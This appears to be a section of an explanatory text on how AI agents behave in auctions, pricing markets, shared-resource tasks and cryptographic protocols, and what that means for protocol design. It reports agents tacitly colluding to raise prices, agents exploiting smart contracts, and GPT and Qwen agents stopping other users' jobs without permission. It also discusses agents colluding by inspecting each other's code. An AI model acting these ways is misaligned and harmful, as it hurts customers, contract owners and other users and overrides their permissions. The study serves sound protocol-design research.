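How well an agent plays depends heavily on the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true value. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value, 90, in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B made a truthful winning bid only once in 30 trials, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the right bidder every time, so the mistakes did little damage in this auction.

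Repeated games give agents more possible strategies. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, but did not know how demand depended on price. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, and the agents could not send each other messages. They soon settled on prices well above the competitive level.

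Small changes in the instructions affected how far prices rose. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, the sellers earned almost as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in the experiment and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another run that warned against price wars, and the agent then charged more. They found similar results with the newer model GPT-5.2.

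Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, repeated the experiment with four sellers and inexpensive models from four companies. Each market ran for 200 periods, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured these shares of the extra profit that a monopolist would earn over competing firms:

| Model | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|
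| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT sellers did not compete harder. Their prices drifted so high that they lost customers, which is not a best response to anything.

High prices can be rational in such a game. If three sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit for that period rises from 0.20 to 0.34. If the others respond by charging the competitive price, everyone's profit falls to about 0.08, so two periods of punishment cost the fourth seller more than it gained. The agents may therefore have found an equilibrium, though customers would prefer lower prices.

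Protocol designers face a similar problem, since agents may act as a coalition without exchanging messages, as these sellers did. The sellers needed many rounds to start acting this way, so the risk is greater in a blockchain, where the same validators interact repeatedly, than in a protocol that runs once.

Agents can also find deviations that the designer overlooked. In December 2025, Anthropic published tests in which agents attacked simulated copies of blockchain smart contracts. Ten models together exploited 207 of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Some models' training data may have included reports of those thefts, so Anthropic also had two of the models search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws and could have stolen \$3,694. The search cost \$3,476 with GPT-5, so an attacker would barely have made a profit.

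Models have improved a great deal since then, and a small profit per search can become a large one. Anthropic told the agents to look for exploits, so the tests measured whether they could find them, not whether they would look unprompted. A rational party in a security proof has both the ability and the inclination to deviate for profit. But a thief can instruct an agent to look for exploits, and the designer should then expect it to find profitable deviations that a human participant would have missed.

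### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model can act alike without coordinating, whereas large coalitions of people are hard to coordinate. A situation that leads one copy to deviate may lead all of them to do so, even when they work for different users. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar preferences, so using models from several companies may help less than it seems to.

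Acting alike can also hurt the agents themselves. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that each send a job to one of two services. Service A can complete six jobs and service B two, so a group that divides well can complete eight. If all nine choose A, the group completes only six. If each agent chose independently, with the best possible probability of choosing A, the group would complete 7.4 on average. Groups did better when every agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In two of the models, this happened even though the share of agents choosing each service was about the same in both cases.

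A similar result appears in road traffic. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), copies of a model reacted the same way to a shared warning about crowding and ended up on the same road. People's reactions varied more, and 129 of the 240 human participants averaged less than an hour per journey, while no agent did.

Halpern and Teague's coin-tossing protocol would fail if the agents running it were copies that always picked the same "random" bits. In the protocol, Alice broadcasts her share because she cannot tell whether Bob and Carol will broadcast theirs. If all three are such copies, then whenever Alice has to broadcast, she knows that Bob and Carol have to as well, so she can withhold her share and be certain of learning the secret alone. If all three work this out, nobody learns the secret. To prevent this, each agent should get its bits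 from a proper random number generator whose output the others cannot see.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Programs, unlike people, can show each other exactly how they will decide. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player ends up worse off, so cooperation is an equilibrium even when the game is played only once.

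The same trick would simplify secret sharing between two players with simultaneous broadcast, because they would not need fake secrets or a hidden last round. Alice's program sends her share only if Bob's program is identical to hers. If Bob submits a program that withholds his share, hers sends nothing, and he never learns the secret.

Applying this to AI agents is harder. Two programs may behave in the same way without being identical, and under the simple rule they would treat each other as enemies. A language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a plan, and what it does also depends on its instructions. Alice also needs to know that Bob is running the program he shows her, and special hardware can help. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted computers that certify which program produced a given output from a given input.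 The certificate does not show that the program behaves well, and Bob could still turn off the machine.

Agents could also use the same technique to collude against a protocol. Members of a coalition usually risk being betrayed by one another, but this risk is lower when the members are programs that can inspect each other.

### When separate agents do worse than one

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared something like a mediator with conversation among AI agents. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages. The users wanted different things from a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. With the model Claude Opus 5, the results were:

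| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

Selfishness explains little of this. In the computing task, many agents took no action, and an agent gains nothing by never starting its user's jobs. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% in groups of sixteen. In another task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent this request, but often had not yet read it. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5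 runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% when they changed nothing.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value for the group as a whole, so the agents were not just grabbing resources for their own users.

The agents had to decide for themselves what to send, whereas a cryptographic protocol would have specified it. More exact instructions helped. In the clinic, adding three rules raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above that of the single agent. The failures still matter for the choice of model, because an agent that stalls or ignores a message harms a protocol as much as a selfish one does, and requiring a deposit, however large, will not make it read its messages.

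### Agents that might break the cryptography

Computational equilibria assume that no efficient program can break the encryption, signatures or commitments. AI systems began to test this assumption seriously in 2026. In November, one of Anthropic's internal models was credited in a paper the company published with finding a new attack on certain problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack needs a quantum computer, and the main encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers rely on lattices.

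In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards of this kind, though the panel expects the attack to improve. It advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards. Three other papers that Anthropic published at the same time supported the security of some lattice systems.

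A broken encryption standard would harm protocols for malicious and rational parties equally, but rational protocols have an additional weakness because players cooperate only as long as they need each other. Katz dismissed Kol and Naor's worry about unravelling because breaking the encryption would take so many rounds. That reply is weaker if Alice's agent expects someone to publish a better attack next year. She can save the encrypted messages, quit today and read Bob's share later, so quitting would only delay her learning the secret.

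Kol and Naor's scheme with lists of unpredictable length avoids this where simultaneous broadcast is available, because it does not rely on any hard problem. Software agents could complete its 49 rounds in seconds, so this protection may be less of a burden for them than for people.

### Rational, malicious or both

The main reason to treat AI agents as rational is that this allows protocols that are impossible against malicious parties, such as fair computation between two parties with suitable incentives. The assumption may also fit agents better than it fits people in some ways, because a user can write down an agent's goal, agents do not get bored over many rounds, and more capable models have so far been more coherent. Ignoring incentives is risky when an agent has been told to make money, because it may search for profitable deviations from the protocol far more thoroughly than a person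 would.

The argument for treating agents as malicious is that the designer rarely knows what an agent will do. Its utilities may change with its task, a fine may encourage it to misbehave, and a stranger may have written its instructions. A proof that covers malicious parties covers all of these cases, as well as confused agents. But the proof holds only if the number of misbehaving parties stays within a limit.

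Mixed models seem to fit the evidence best, since the experiments found both agents that respond to incentives and agents that fail for no gain. Under Abraham and colleagues' strictest threshold, seven agents can replace a mediator even if one is selfish and another is faulty. If three of the agents are copies of one model and might deviate together, the designer should allow for a coalition of three as well as the faulty agent, which raises the minimum to thirteen agents.

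If copies of one model make up a third of the agents, adding more agents in the same proportions does not help, because this threshold requires any coalition to be smaller than a third of the group. The designer would have to limit the share of participants that use the same model, and would need a way to check which model each one runs.
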